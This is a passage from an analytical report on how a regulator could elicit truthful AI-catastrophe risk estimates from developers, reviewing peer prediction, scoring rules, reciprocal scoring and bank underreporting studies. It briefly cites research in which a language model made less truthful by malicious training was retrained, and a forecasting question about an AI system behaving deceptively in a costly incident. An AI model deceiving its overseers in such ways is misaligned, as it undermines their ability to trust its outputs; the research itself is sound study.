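*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) examines what is possible when the organiser asks only for observations, not predictions, and publishes a running tally of the answers. Under its rule, a respondent who gives the same answer as a peer earns one point divided by that answer's share of the tally. If 20% of past answers were "bad", a match on "bad" earns 5 points and a match on "good" earns 1.25. Someone who knows only the tally expects 1 point from either answer.

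The rule makes honesty an equilibrium when all respondents have a prior close to the tally and each observation makes its own answer more likely by a larger factor than any other answer. The two developers from the earlier example do not have such priors. After a good result, the optimistic one would put the chance of a bad report at about 4.5%, and the pessimistic one would put it at 30%. If they expect their peers to be honest, their expected payments are:

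| Developer | Result seen | Expected payment for "bad" | Expected payment for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Bad | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| Optimistic | Good | 0.22 | 1.19 |
| Pessimistic | Bad | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| Pessimistic | Good | 1.50 | 0.88 |

The optimist does best by answering "good" and the pessimist by answering "bad", whatever their tests showed. Their answers would reflect their priors, but the government would mistake them for test results.

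Faltings and colleagues prove that changing the payment formula can't fix this in general. People with different priors and opposite observations can end up with the same beliefs, as the two camera buyers do. If a rule collects only their observations, each possible report has the same expected payment for both people, so the rule can't make honesty strictly best for both.

They then require only that the tally approach the true frequencies over time, even if some individuals lie. This is also impossible if people may update their beliefs in any way, or if their priors may take any value. They therefore require "informed" priors, which lie on the same side of the tally as the truth. For example, if the tally understates the frequency of bad results, no informed respondent may expect a frequency lower than the tally's. When people's priors differ, this condition is enough for questions with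 two possible answers, provided that seeing a result makes people expect it more often from others, but it is not enough for questions with three or more.

AI developers would probably fail this condition as well. If the tally is 20% and their priors are 5% and 60%, the truth can't be on the same side of the tally as both priors. The condition could hold only if the tally were already exactly right, which would leave little need for a survey. These theorems don't apply to Witkowski and Parkes's method because it also collects predictions.

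### Larger groups and the evidence so far

A more recent result allows priors to differ if there are enough respondents. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a method in which an "expert" predicts one respondent's answer, sees another respondent's answer, and predicts again. The second respondent earns more the more her answer improves the expert's prediction. A lie that exploits one expert's unusual prior will tend to fail with the others, so a large and varied group makes lying less profitable. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the numbers of experts and respondents are both at least

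(16(I₀ + L₀) ÷ ε) × log((I₀ + L₀) ÷ ε + |A| ÷ δ)

Here ε is the most anyone could expect to gain by lying, δ is the chance the guarantee fails, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how strongly one person's answer can change the probability of another's, and L₀ limits how far people's priors can differ. Both are logarithms of ratios.

For the two developers, I₀ is at least log(15 ÷ 5), or 1.10, and L₀ is at least log(60 ÷ 5), or 2.48. With two possible answers, a maximum gain of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, about 2,500 experts and 2,500 respondents are enough under the formula. Fewer might work in practice, since the formula doesn't give the minimum, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

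The theorem also assumes that experts' and respondents' priors are random draws from the same population. If the most optimistic people tend to end up running the leading companies, as Trout suspects, developers are not a random sample of the people who understand AI.

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on language models. They used rewards based on peer prediction to retrain a model with 8 billion parameters that malicious training had made less truthful. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert was a far smaller model with 0.135 billion parameters. The experiment shows that such rewards can shape what a model learns to answer, but a company is a very different respondent because it wants to reduce its fee and can consult lawyers.

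Evidence from people is less encouraging. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check and found the evidence for them sparse and weak. He does not yet recommend using them in policy. He describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game and could see what each outcome would pay. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth, and a group paid a flat amount was more honest. This was a hard test for peer prediction, because the game made cheating unusually easy and honesty took no effort. But developers would also face one another repeatedly, with far more money at stake.

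### Recovering the evidence does not settle the prior

Witkowski and Parkes point out that when priors are private, the signals are the only objective information the organiser collects. They suggest that the organiser publish the share of positive signals and let readers combine it with their own priors. This suits hotel guests, who can each decide where to stay, but a government has to charge a developer a single fee.

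In the earlier example, the optimist started at 0.1% and the pessimist at 20%. Even if a perfect method revealed the worrying test result that both had seen, the fee for a $100 billion catastrophe would still be $400 million if the government used the optimist's prior and $50 billion if it used the pessimist's.

Revealing more evidence can narrow the gap. If five developers each held one such result, and the results were independent, revealing all five would make the two possible fees differ by a factor of about two instead of 125. This assumes that the optimist and the pessimist agree on how strongly each result points to danger. An optimist who thinks a failed test is weak evidence about the real world would hardly change their estimate of the danger.

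A regulator can't resolve the disagreement about AI catastrophe by paying developers for truthful answers about the catastrophe itself. The methods of Radanovic and Faltings and of Dasgupta and Ghosh need several similar questions, and an unprecedented catastrophe provides only one. The regulator could instead ask about hundreds of capability tests, but honest answers would establish only how the models had performed. Optimists and pessimists would still disagree about how often models with those results go on to cause a catastrophe, and they would have no past cases to estimate this from.

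## Scoring developers on events that can be checked

If a regulator asks developers about events it can later observe, it can pay each one according to how well its answer matched what happened. The regulator doesn't have to compare a developer's answers with anyone else's, so it no longer matters whether developers share a prior. But this approach fails for human extinction, the worst outcome the indemnity fee is supposed to cover.

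### Why a proper scoring rule needs no common prior

Suppose the government asks a developer for the chance that one of its AI agents will break into another company's systems within a year. The developer reports a probability *r*. Under the quadratic rule, it loses (1 − *r*)² points from a fixed payment if the event happens and *r*² points if it doesn't. If the developer believes the probability is *p*, it expects to lose

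p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The developer can't change the first term on the right. The second term is zero if it reports what it believes and positive if it reports anything else. A developer that believes 20% expects to lose 0.16 points if it reports 20% and about 0.18 if it reports 5%. Nobody else's beliefs or reports appear in the formula, so an optimist and a pessimist both do best by being honest, even if each considers the other's prior absurd.

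Lehmann notes that honesty is then the best strategy whatever other people do, as long as respondents care only about their average payment and not about risk. This holds even if the government checks only some of the answers. It could, for example, check a random tenth and pay ten times as much for each, which would help with capability tests that are expensive to run.

Extinction is different because the government can check the developer's report only if extinction has not happened. The developer's expected loss is then (1 − *p*)*r*², which is smallest when *r* is zero. A developer that believes the risk is 20% and one that believes it is 0.1% would both report zero. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks staff for the chance that their firm will go bankrupt but can pay them only if it survives.

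In theory, the government could pay part of the reward in advance, giving the developer 2*r* − *r*² points immediately and another 1 − 2*r* points if the deadline passed without a catastrophe. A developer that valued both payments equally would again do best by reporting honestly. But if the deadline were decades away and the developer valued the later payment half as much, it would do best by reporting 55% when it believed 10%. Adding interest to the later payment could correct this only if the government knew how much each developer valued future money.

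The quadratic rule's weak penalty for small errors matters even more at very low probabilities. A developer that believes 1% and reports 0.01% expects to lose 0.0001 points, so each point would have to be worth about $200 billion for that loss to outweigh a $20 million saving on the fee.

### Choosing events to ask about

The government could ask about more common events instead, such as another incident like the attack on Hugging Face, or a model passing a set threshold on a dangerous-capability test. Each question needs a precise event and a deadline. Someone other than the developer has to decide whether the event happened, because a developer that had forecast few incidents could otherwise improve its score by not looking for them.

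Events that are also informative about catastrophe are harder to find. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate considerably. Most considered a "conditional tree", a sequence of events at three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, in which each event changes the probability of what follows.

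The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions and selected the most promising for closer study. They ranked them by "value of information", the amount by which the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average:

value of information = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

Here *p* is the person's current estimate of the probability of the catastrophe, and *q* is the chance of the indicator event. The estimate would become *p*₁ if the event happened and *p*₀ if it didn't. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the person is certain and highest when their estimate is 50%.

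One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. This person gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would cut large numbers of people off from their money, elections, housing or the internet. The forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if this happened and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would therefore remove 25% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average. The other superforecasters thought the event much more likely but would change their extinction estimates far less because of it, so the group's average reduction of 3.55% came mainly from one respondent.

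The table gives the results for five of the questions. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%.

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters: chance of event | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Experts: chance of event | Experts: uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting or other basic services | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
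| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap and feasible | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| Developers or experts conclude that a leading AI system behaved deceptively in a costly incident | 32% | 0.98% | 66% | 0.85% |
| AI buys more than $1 million of goods or services a year on its own | 35% | 0.02% | 54% | 0.98% |

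At most eight superforecasters and five experts answered each of these questions, and the differences between individual questions were not statistically significant. But for the superforecasters, the new questions for 2030 were on average nine times more informative than popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

On the question about deception, a forecast of 66% would lose 0.12 points if such an incident happened by 2030, and a forecast of 32% would lose 0.46. If it didn't happen, they would lose 0.44 and 0.10 respectively. The government could therefore reward the better forecast without first deciding whose prior was right. But the dispute about extinction would continue. After such an incident, the superforecasters would roughly triple their estimate, which would still leave it below 1%, and the experts would raise theirs by about a tenth. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023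 study also found that short-term questions would do little to reduce the disagreement.

Questions that resolve sooner may also be less informative. The experts expected the average question for 2030 to remove 0.63% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for questions that resolve between 2040 and 2070. A regulator that wanted results every few months would probably have to use events even less connected to catastrophe.

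The interviews took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. For each question, the model proposed an event that should resolve within a 30-day window, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved around the time it resolved. The best models, from the first half of 2026, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. Newer models may do better, but regulators probably can't leave the choice of questions to AI yet.

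### What a good record is worth

A government could use a developer's record to adjust the developer's other estimates. Suppose a developer gives 200 events a 5% chance each, and 24 happen instead of the expected ten. The developer has understated the odds by a factor of about 2.6. If the government applied the same correction to the developer's estimate of catastrophe, an estimate of 0.4% would become about 1%.

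The record could also determine how much the developer's estimate counts. If the developer says 0.4% and an independent panel says 5%, equal weights give 2.7%, or a $2.7 billion fee for a $100 billion catastrophe. If a poor record reduced the developer's weight to 10%, the fee would rise to about $4.5 billion.

Both methods assume that people who forecast common events well are also good at forecasting a disaster that has never happened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

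Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would reveal little about which developer's estimate is right. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only about 1.1 times as likely if the first is right as if the second is. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the first developer by a factor of 20.

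A developer could also use a good record to deceive the government. It could answer every checkable question honestly for years and understate only the risk of catastrophe, where nobody could catch the lie.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) replace the missing outcome with the judgement of other forecasters. The organiser divides people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and look for the truth, she should do the same.

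The forecasters could also settle on a bad answer. If three people win a prize only when they all give the same number, they can all say zero without doing any work. Karger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that anyone who does the work expects others who do so to reach the same answer. The last condition, which they call a common prior, doesn't hold between optimists and pessimists about AI.

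In the first experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for $100 prizes by predicting the outcomes. A second group, under reciprocal scoring, competed for the same prizes by predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the same prizes in a random draw. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. Reciprocal scoring therefore produced forecasts about as accurate as those scored against outcomes, and more accurate than the control group's. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of possibilities that participants gave, it did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes.

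Lehmann points out that participants had to predict a panel of experts rather than a second group like their own. They may have assumed that the experts would be mostly right, which would have given them an unusually good reason to look for the truth.

In the second experiment, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many American Covid-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported figures that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

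The teams agreed with each other but weren't accurate. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

Another problem is that a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But outsiders have almost no chance of finding an AI company's unpublished test result, so the payment would encourage the company to leave that result out of its forecast.

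The method also becomes hard to interpret when two camps know each other's views. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize, so she reports a weighted average of her own belief and the forecast she expects from others. Her belief and that expected forecast are the same in the model because nobody starts with an opinion and everyone receives unbiased evidence. But suppose a team of sceptics puts the probability at 0.12%, a concerned team puts it at 20%, and both care equally about the truth and the prize. If each team anticipates how the other will respond, the sceptics will report about 7% and the concerned team about 13%. The teams will seem to have moved closer together although nobody has changed her mind. If they cared only about the prize, they could settle on any number that both teams expected.

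Mixing the two camps within each team would make the median depend on how many sceptics the organiser recruited. The method would be better used to ask people separately for their own belief and for their prediction of the other camp's, and pay only for the prediction. McCaslin and colleagues asked their superforecasters for both. The predictions can show how well one camp understands the other, but not which is right.

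### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later forecaster in place of the outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, and the last forecast then serves as the answer. The last few people receive a flat fee, so nobody's pay depends on a forecast made just after her own, which she might easily influence. Everyone else receives

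payment = z log(q ÷ q₀) + (1 − z) log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − q₀))

where *q* is her forecast, *q*₀ is the one before it and *z* is the last one. Someone who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.13 points if the last forecast is 30%, and loses 0.08 if it is 5%. People who simply repeat the previous forecast earn nothing, which makes it unprofitable for everyone to give the same number without thinking.

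Each person does best by reporting what she expects the last forecast to be. If everyone shares a prior, that expectation equals her own belief, because the last forecaster will have more information than she has, but she can't predict whether the extra information will raise or lower the estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore assume that all participants share a prior and that this is common knowledge.

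This fails with the optimist and the pessimist who saw the same worrying test result and ended up at 0.4% and 50%. Suppose Ann thinks the last forecaster will have seen no further evidence and is equally likely to be like the optimist or like the pessimist. She will do best by reporting about 25%, whatever she believes.

### When the forecaster has a stake in the answer

Even a proper scoring rule can fail if the forecaster gains something else from a false answer. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes consider a city that asks experts about the risk of extreme weather before it decides how much to spend on flood barriers. Some experts have ties to construction companies, while others own property that the barriers would make less valuable. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment rule with a limited budget can guarantee the decision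 that honest answers would have produced, unless the decision does not depend on the answers.

Under the quadratic rule, a small enough lie always pays if the fee is proportional to the report. A lie of one percentage point gains ten times as much as a lie of a tenth of a point but costs a hundred times as much, so shrinking the lie reduces its cost faster than its gain.

Suppose a developer's fee is $100 million multiplied by the reported probability of a serious incident next year, and the government sets aside $1 billion for quadratic payments. If the developer is the only respondent, it does best to report five points less than it believes, such as 15% instead of 20%, which cuts its fee by $5 million. If it shares the budget with nine independent forecasters and the fee depends on the average report, it will still understate by five points but save only $500,000. Doubling the fee rate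 would quadruple both savings.

Raising the payments would mean setting aside $1 billion to protect a $20 million fee, which would make little sense. Recruiting independent forecasters is cheaper. But if the other nine forecasters were also companies that would gain from a lower fee, all ten would understate their forecasts and the fee would again be $5 million too low.

Wüthrich and colleagues also propose concentrating the payments where the decision depends most on the reports. If the fee rose steeply only between 5% and 10%, mistakes in that range would be especially expensive. They prove that, for a certain family of decision rules, no other method can do much better.

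They obtain a stronger result for experts who have no stake of their own but might accept a bribe. With a large enough budget, the payments can make bribery so ineffective that nobody offers a bribe, and the experts answer honestly. This is encouraging for the independent experts in Trout's survey, but not for the developers, who have their own stake in the fee.

Trout would avoid this problem by calculating each developer's fee without that developer's own report, but then the fee would not reflect what the developer privately knows about its models.

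## Tests that separate honest optimism from strategic underreporting

A developer that reports a 0.5% chance of a serious incident may believe that figure, or it may believe 2% and underreport to lower its fee. Economists call this an identification problem, because different causes would produce the same observation. To solve it, the government needs a second observation that would differ between an honest developer and one that underreports.

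### What a change in the fee can reveal

Suppose a developer pays a fee of *F* dollars multiplied by the probability *r* that it reports. The government also scores the report with the quadratic rule, and each point is worth *k* dollars. If the developer believes the probability is *b*, its expected cost is

Fr + k(r − b)² + a constant

A slightly higher report adds *F* to the cost through the fee and 2*k*(*r* − *b*) through the score. The cost is lowest where the two add up to zero, which gives

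report = belief − F ÷ 2k

If *F* is $30 million and *k* is $1 billion, the developer underreports the risk by 1.5 percentage points. A developer that believes the risk is 2% reports 0.5%, saves $450,000 on the fee and expects to lose $225,000 on the score.

The government knows *F* and *k*, so it could add 1.5 points to every report, but that would overcharge a developer that tells the truth even when lying would save it money. The government therefore has to find out which kind of developer it has, which it can do by changing the fee.

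| Fee per unit of reported probability | Report of an honest optimist who believes 0.5% | Report of a strategic developer that believes 2% |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $15 million | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| Zero | 0.5% | 2% |

The government could estimate the last row without abolishing the fee. Halving the fee raises the strategic developer's report by 0.75 points, so removing the other half should raise it by another 0.75.

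This works only if nothing else changes between the two reports. It also misses any shading unrelated to the fee. A high estimate might bring stricter rules or frighten investors, and those risks would remain if the fee fell to zero. Trout's plan to leave each developer's answer out of its own fee has the same limitation. The government could double the score payments instead, which would halve the shading whatever its motive. If the report then rose from 0.5% to 1.25%, the government could infer that it was still 0.75 percentage points below the developer's true estimate.

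The fee also has to be small compared with the payments. At $50 million, the formula gives 2.5 points of shading, so every strategic developer that believes 2.5% or less reports zero, and the government can't tell them apart. A fee equal to the expected loss from a $100 billion catastrophe would set *F* at $100 billion. Keeping the shading to a tenth of a point would then require a *k* of $50 trillion, even if somebody could score the forecast.

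A fee change also doesn't show where a belief came from. The honest optimist in the table may have reached 0.5% by weighing the evidence, or may have persuaded itself to come down from 5% because the company's future depended on a low estimate. In either case, it would report 0.5% at every fee.

### Several estimates of the same risk

Banks are also tempted to underreport risk. Under Basel II, an international agreement, large banks can use their own estimates of borrowers' default risk to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and it is expensive to raise, so a low risk estimate saves the bank money.

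Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied loans that several banks had made jointly. American regulators required these banks to report their default estimates every quarter. The sample covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they compared each bank's estimate with the median of all the reported estimates. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

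Such gaps could come from honest disagreement, so they checked whether the gaps were related to the banks' need for capital. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default estimates were on average 0.07 percentage points lower; the median estimate was 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the estimates of banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point. For a typical loan, that could change the required capital by about a third.

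Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, because banks with little capital might be run by people who worry less about risk. The relation between capital and risk estimates remained. It was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves the bank more, and for borrowers without publicly traded shares, about whom outsiders know less.

The study's most useful check compares banks' reported risk estimates with the interest rates they charged. A bank that privately considers a borrower risky will want a higher rate, whatever it tells the regulator. Banks with less capital charged more interest per point of reported risk, and their reported estimates explained less of the variation in their rates. Both results suggest that these banks knew more about the risk than they reported, but only eight banks had enough loans for this comparison.

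The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), keeps the main result. But other studies suggest that much of the variation between banks has other causes. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013), Firestone and Rezende compared nine large American banks and found that their default estimates differed substantially, though only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues report that the highest and lowest estimates for the same borrower typically differ by 0.51 percentage points, about 90% of the median estimate. They examine whether this is because the banks' risk models can respond differently to the same information.

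A regulator could run the same kind of test on AI developers. The developer, an independent evaluator and a government institute would each estimate the chance that a particular model will cause a defined incident within a year. The regulator would then check whether developers' estimates fall further below the other two when developers have more to gain from a low fee.

A gap between the developer's estimate and outsiders' estimates would be weak evidence of underreporting on its own. If outsiders put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and the developer puts it at 0.5%, one unpublished test result that is four times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe would justify the whole difference. Banks that lend to the same borrower also have some private information, but a developer has far more about its own model.

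The link with financial pressure could also be misleading, because a low estimate can cause the pressure. A company that sincerely sees little danger may borrow more and build faster, and then have a greater need for a low fee. Plosser and Santos had less reason to worry about this, because a low default estimate makes a bank's capital ratio look better, yet they found the low estimates at banks whose ratios looked worse.

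The hardest problem is the small number of developers. Suppose a regulator ranks five of them by financial pressure and again by how far their estimates fall below the outsiders' median. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would still match perfectly one time in 120. They would differ by at most one swap of neighbours one time in 24, and by at most two such swaps about one time in nine. With only three developers, unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in six.

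Assessing more models would not solve this, because ten estimates from the same company come from the same managers and methods. There is also no record to start from, because AI leaders' public statements refer to different events and periods. For their estimates to be comparable, the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would have to answer the same question as the developers.

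### Reports that events can contradict

Comparing banks with each other can show which ones report the least risk, but not whether they all report too little. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compares banks' reports with their later losses. The reported figure is "value at risk", a loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that reports accurately should exceed its figure about 0.63 times a quarter on average. This holds for both cautious and reckless banks, because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger figure.

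The main sample is 497 quarterly reports from 16 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The banks exceeded their figures an average of 0.09 times a quarter before the financial crisis and 1.52 times a quarter from 2007 to 2009. The average for the whole sample was 0.54, which would look accurate on its own.

Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and removed effects common to all banks in a quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its reported figure an average of 1.17 more times in the next quarter. They estimate such a bank was understating its risk by about 20%. The effect was strongest just after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, when regulators most needed accurate reports.

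An honest mistake could produce the same pattern. Banks that were badly prepared for the crisis may have lost capital and had risk models that stopped working. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the penalties. A bank whose losses exceed its reported figure up to four times in a year faces no special scrutiny. After a fifth time, it has to defend its model to the regulator, and its capital requirement can rise. A bank just below the threshold therefore has a stronger reason to report cautiously than one above it, which already faces much of the penalty and has less to lose from another bad quarter.

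They assumed that the quality of banks' models does not change suddenly at this step. Banks that could expect to be just above it exceeded their figures 2.48 times in the next quarter, while banks just below it did so 0.50 times. Low capital also had a stronger effect above the step. This is good but not conclusive evidence that incentives matter, because only 24 of the quarterly observations were above the step, and banks with more past failures may also have had somewhat worse models. Sizova has since collected a larger sample and also presents evidence of underreporting.

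For AI developers, the closest equivalent would be to compare their reports before and after a change in the fee. No government charges an indemnity fee yet, so there is no change to study. A researcher could look at other times when a low estimate became more valuable, such as the months before a share offering. But companies also release new models and discover new dangers in those months, and either could change an honest estimate.

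A lottery would remove this problem. Suppose the government asks one developer for the probabilities of 400 events that it can check later. Before the developer answers, the government randomly picks 200 events that will affect the fee and tells the developer which they are. The developer's average belief should be about the same for both groups, so a lower average report in the fee group would be a sign of shading. If the answers typically vary by about five percentage points, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about half a point. Shading of 1.5 points would be three times that, so it would be hard to mistake for chance.

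This test is more promising than a comparison across five companies because it needs only one. It also gives a result before any of the events happen, although the developer must still expect the government to score its answers.

A developer that understood the test could pass it by shading all 400 answers equally. It would then pay for inaccurate answers to the 200 questions that don't affect its fee. Under the quadratic rule, its best choice would be to shade every answer by 0.75 points instead of 1.5, which would halve its gain. If the fee depended on only one question in ten, its gain would fall to a tenth. So the lottery would discourage shading even when the test failed to detect it.

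The lottery can't test the estimate of catastrophe itself, however, because that is a single question with no outcome to score.

It is also hard to conclude much from a few firms. Begley and colleagues note that 16 banks are too few for the statistical method that treats each bank as one independent case, so most of their results treat each quarter as a case instead. A study of the leading AI developers would have even fewer companies and a much shorter history.

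### What people do with their own money

In August 2007, Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG told investors that he could hardly imagine losing a dollar on certain mortgage deals, which later helped cause the financial crisis. His statement is equally consistent with hiding the danger and with not seeing it. An official inquiry later concluded that there had been warnings inside financial institutions, which suggests that people on Wall Street knew of the danger.

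Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether Wall Street employees were honestly optimistic about housing by looking at the homes they bought for themselves. They took 400 names from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, which means bundling mortgages and selling shares in the bundles. Most of these people were middle managers who priced or traded securitised products. A manager might praise mortgages at work because his bonus depended on it, but he had no such reason to overpay for his own house. If he expected a crash, he should have sold property or at least bought no more.

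Cheng and colleagues compared these managers with 400 analysts who covered other industries and 400 lawyers outside real estate. Public records showed what each of them bought and sold.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought an additional or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought an additional or more expensive home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
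| Bought an additional or more expensive home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers bought more than the analysts in all three years and sold less. Most of the single-year differences are too small to be reliable, but the 2005 gap in purchases is statistically significant. It was also larger in Southern California than in New York, although prices in California rose and fell further. Over the decade, the managers' property did worse than that of either comparison group.

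Large bonuses might explain some of the purchases. The incomes that managers stated when they bought homes rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, against 16% for the analysts. But Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers bought more cautiously relative to their income, as people who expected their bonuses to disappear would have. The study can't rule out that some managers protected themselves by betting against housing shares, or that they knew about problems with the riskiest mortgages, which they didn't take out themselves. Still, it is strong evidence against the idea that most of them saw the crash coming and kept quiet.

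Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, studied the personal finances of chief executives at 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. These executives held options to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Because an executive's job and much of his wealth already depend on the company, a cautious one should use his options once they are worth a lot, sell the shares and invest elsewhere. An executive who instead holds his options for years probably expects the share price to keep rising.

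Malmendier and Tate classified 85 of 661 executives as overconfident because they held an option until its last year, usually the tenth. Their second measure covered executives who had repeatedly kept options after the fifth year although the share price was at least 67% above the fixed price. This was true of 58 of the 113 executives they could classify that way.

An executive might also hold his stock options because he has good news that investors have not heard. Holding them should then earn him more. But the executives on the second measure earned no more on average than they would have by cashing in their options and buying a stock index fund. They beat the market only 46% of the time. Malmendier and Tate also consider taxes, a taste for risk and procrastination as explanations. They reject procrastination partly because more than two-thirds of the executives who held options to the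 final year had made other trades in the two years before.

This is now the most common measure in research on overconfident executives, according to a review by Malmendier and Tate (2015). *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* compares it with detailed assessments of executives' personalities and reports that executives who hold their options too long have many of the traits that psychologists associate with overconfidence, including lower general ability. The measure is still rough, since the two versions described here have a correlation of only 0.25 and often classify different executives as overconfident.

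Personal investments would be harder to interpret in the case of AI. The managers had a reason to prepare for a housing crash because it would have left them alive but poorer, whereas selling shares can't prepare anyone for human extinction. Suppose an executive thinks his company's shares will be worth ten times as much if all goes well and nothing after a catastrophe. If he puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, he still expects them to be worth 7.5 times as much as today. He might therefore keep every share even if his private estimate of the risk would make the indemnity fee enormous.

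People's savings also reveal little about how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the world may end soon has less reason to save for old age. But a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is only about 1% a year, which should affect savings roughly as much as an interest rate one percentage point lower. Differences in age, family and income would easily hide an effect of that size.

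The test is more useful for disasters that people would survive. If an accident could ruin one company without ruining the rest of the economy, employees who privately expected it would want to sell their shares in that company. A regulator could check whether the staff who run dangerous-capability tests sell more than their colleagues. This would produce hundreds of observations even though there are few developers. But shares in a private company don't trade freely, the records are not public, and employees sell for many other reasons, such as buying a house. Employees who knew the regulator was watching could also keep a few shares to appear optimistic.

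It also matters whose belief a company's report represents. Cheng and colleagues studied middle managers because those managers were closest to the mortgage market, while Malmendier and Tate studied the people who made the final decisions. A safety engineer at an AI company may be worried even if its chief executive is not. The company's report could then state the signer's sincere belief but mislead readers about what the company knows.

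### Beliefs shaped by interest

The securitisation managers appear to have believed in the housing market, and they were wrong. Their careers depended on rising prices, which may have shaped their beliefs. They would still have passed a regulator's test for sincerity.

| Test | Honest optimism | Strategic underreporting | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare estimates of the same model | A low estimate, whatever the company has to gain | Lower when the company has more to gain | Lower when the company has more to gain |
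| Remove the fee from some questions | No change | Reports rise | No immediate change |
| Look at personal investments | They fit the report | They may show more caution than the report | They fit the report |
| Check forecasts against events | No consistent error on questions where the company has an interest | Too low where the fee applies | Too low where the company has an interest, even without a fee |

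Some evidence suggests that incentives can change what people sincerely believe. Cheng and colleagues found that the managers whose own property did especially badly included those on the selling side of the business and those whose firms' shares fell furthest in the crisis. People who sold mortgage products had a particularly strong interest in believing that the products were safe. Cheng and colleagues also cite work by Cole, Kanz and Klapper on how badly designed incentives can distort beliefs, and a theory by the economist Roland Bénabou in which wishful thinking spreads among colleagues until a whole firm ignores bad news.

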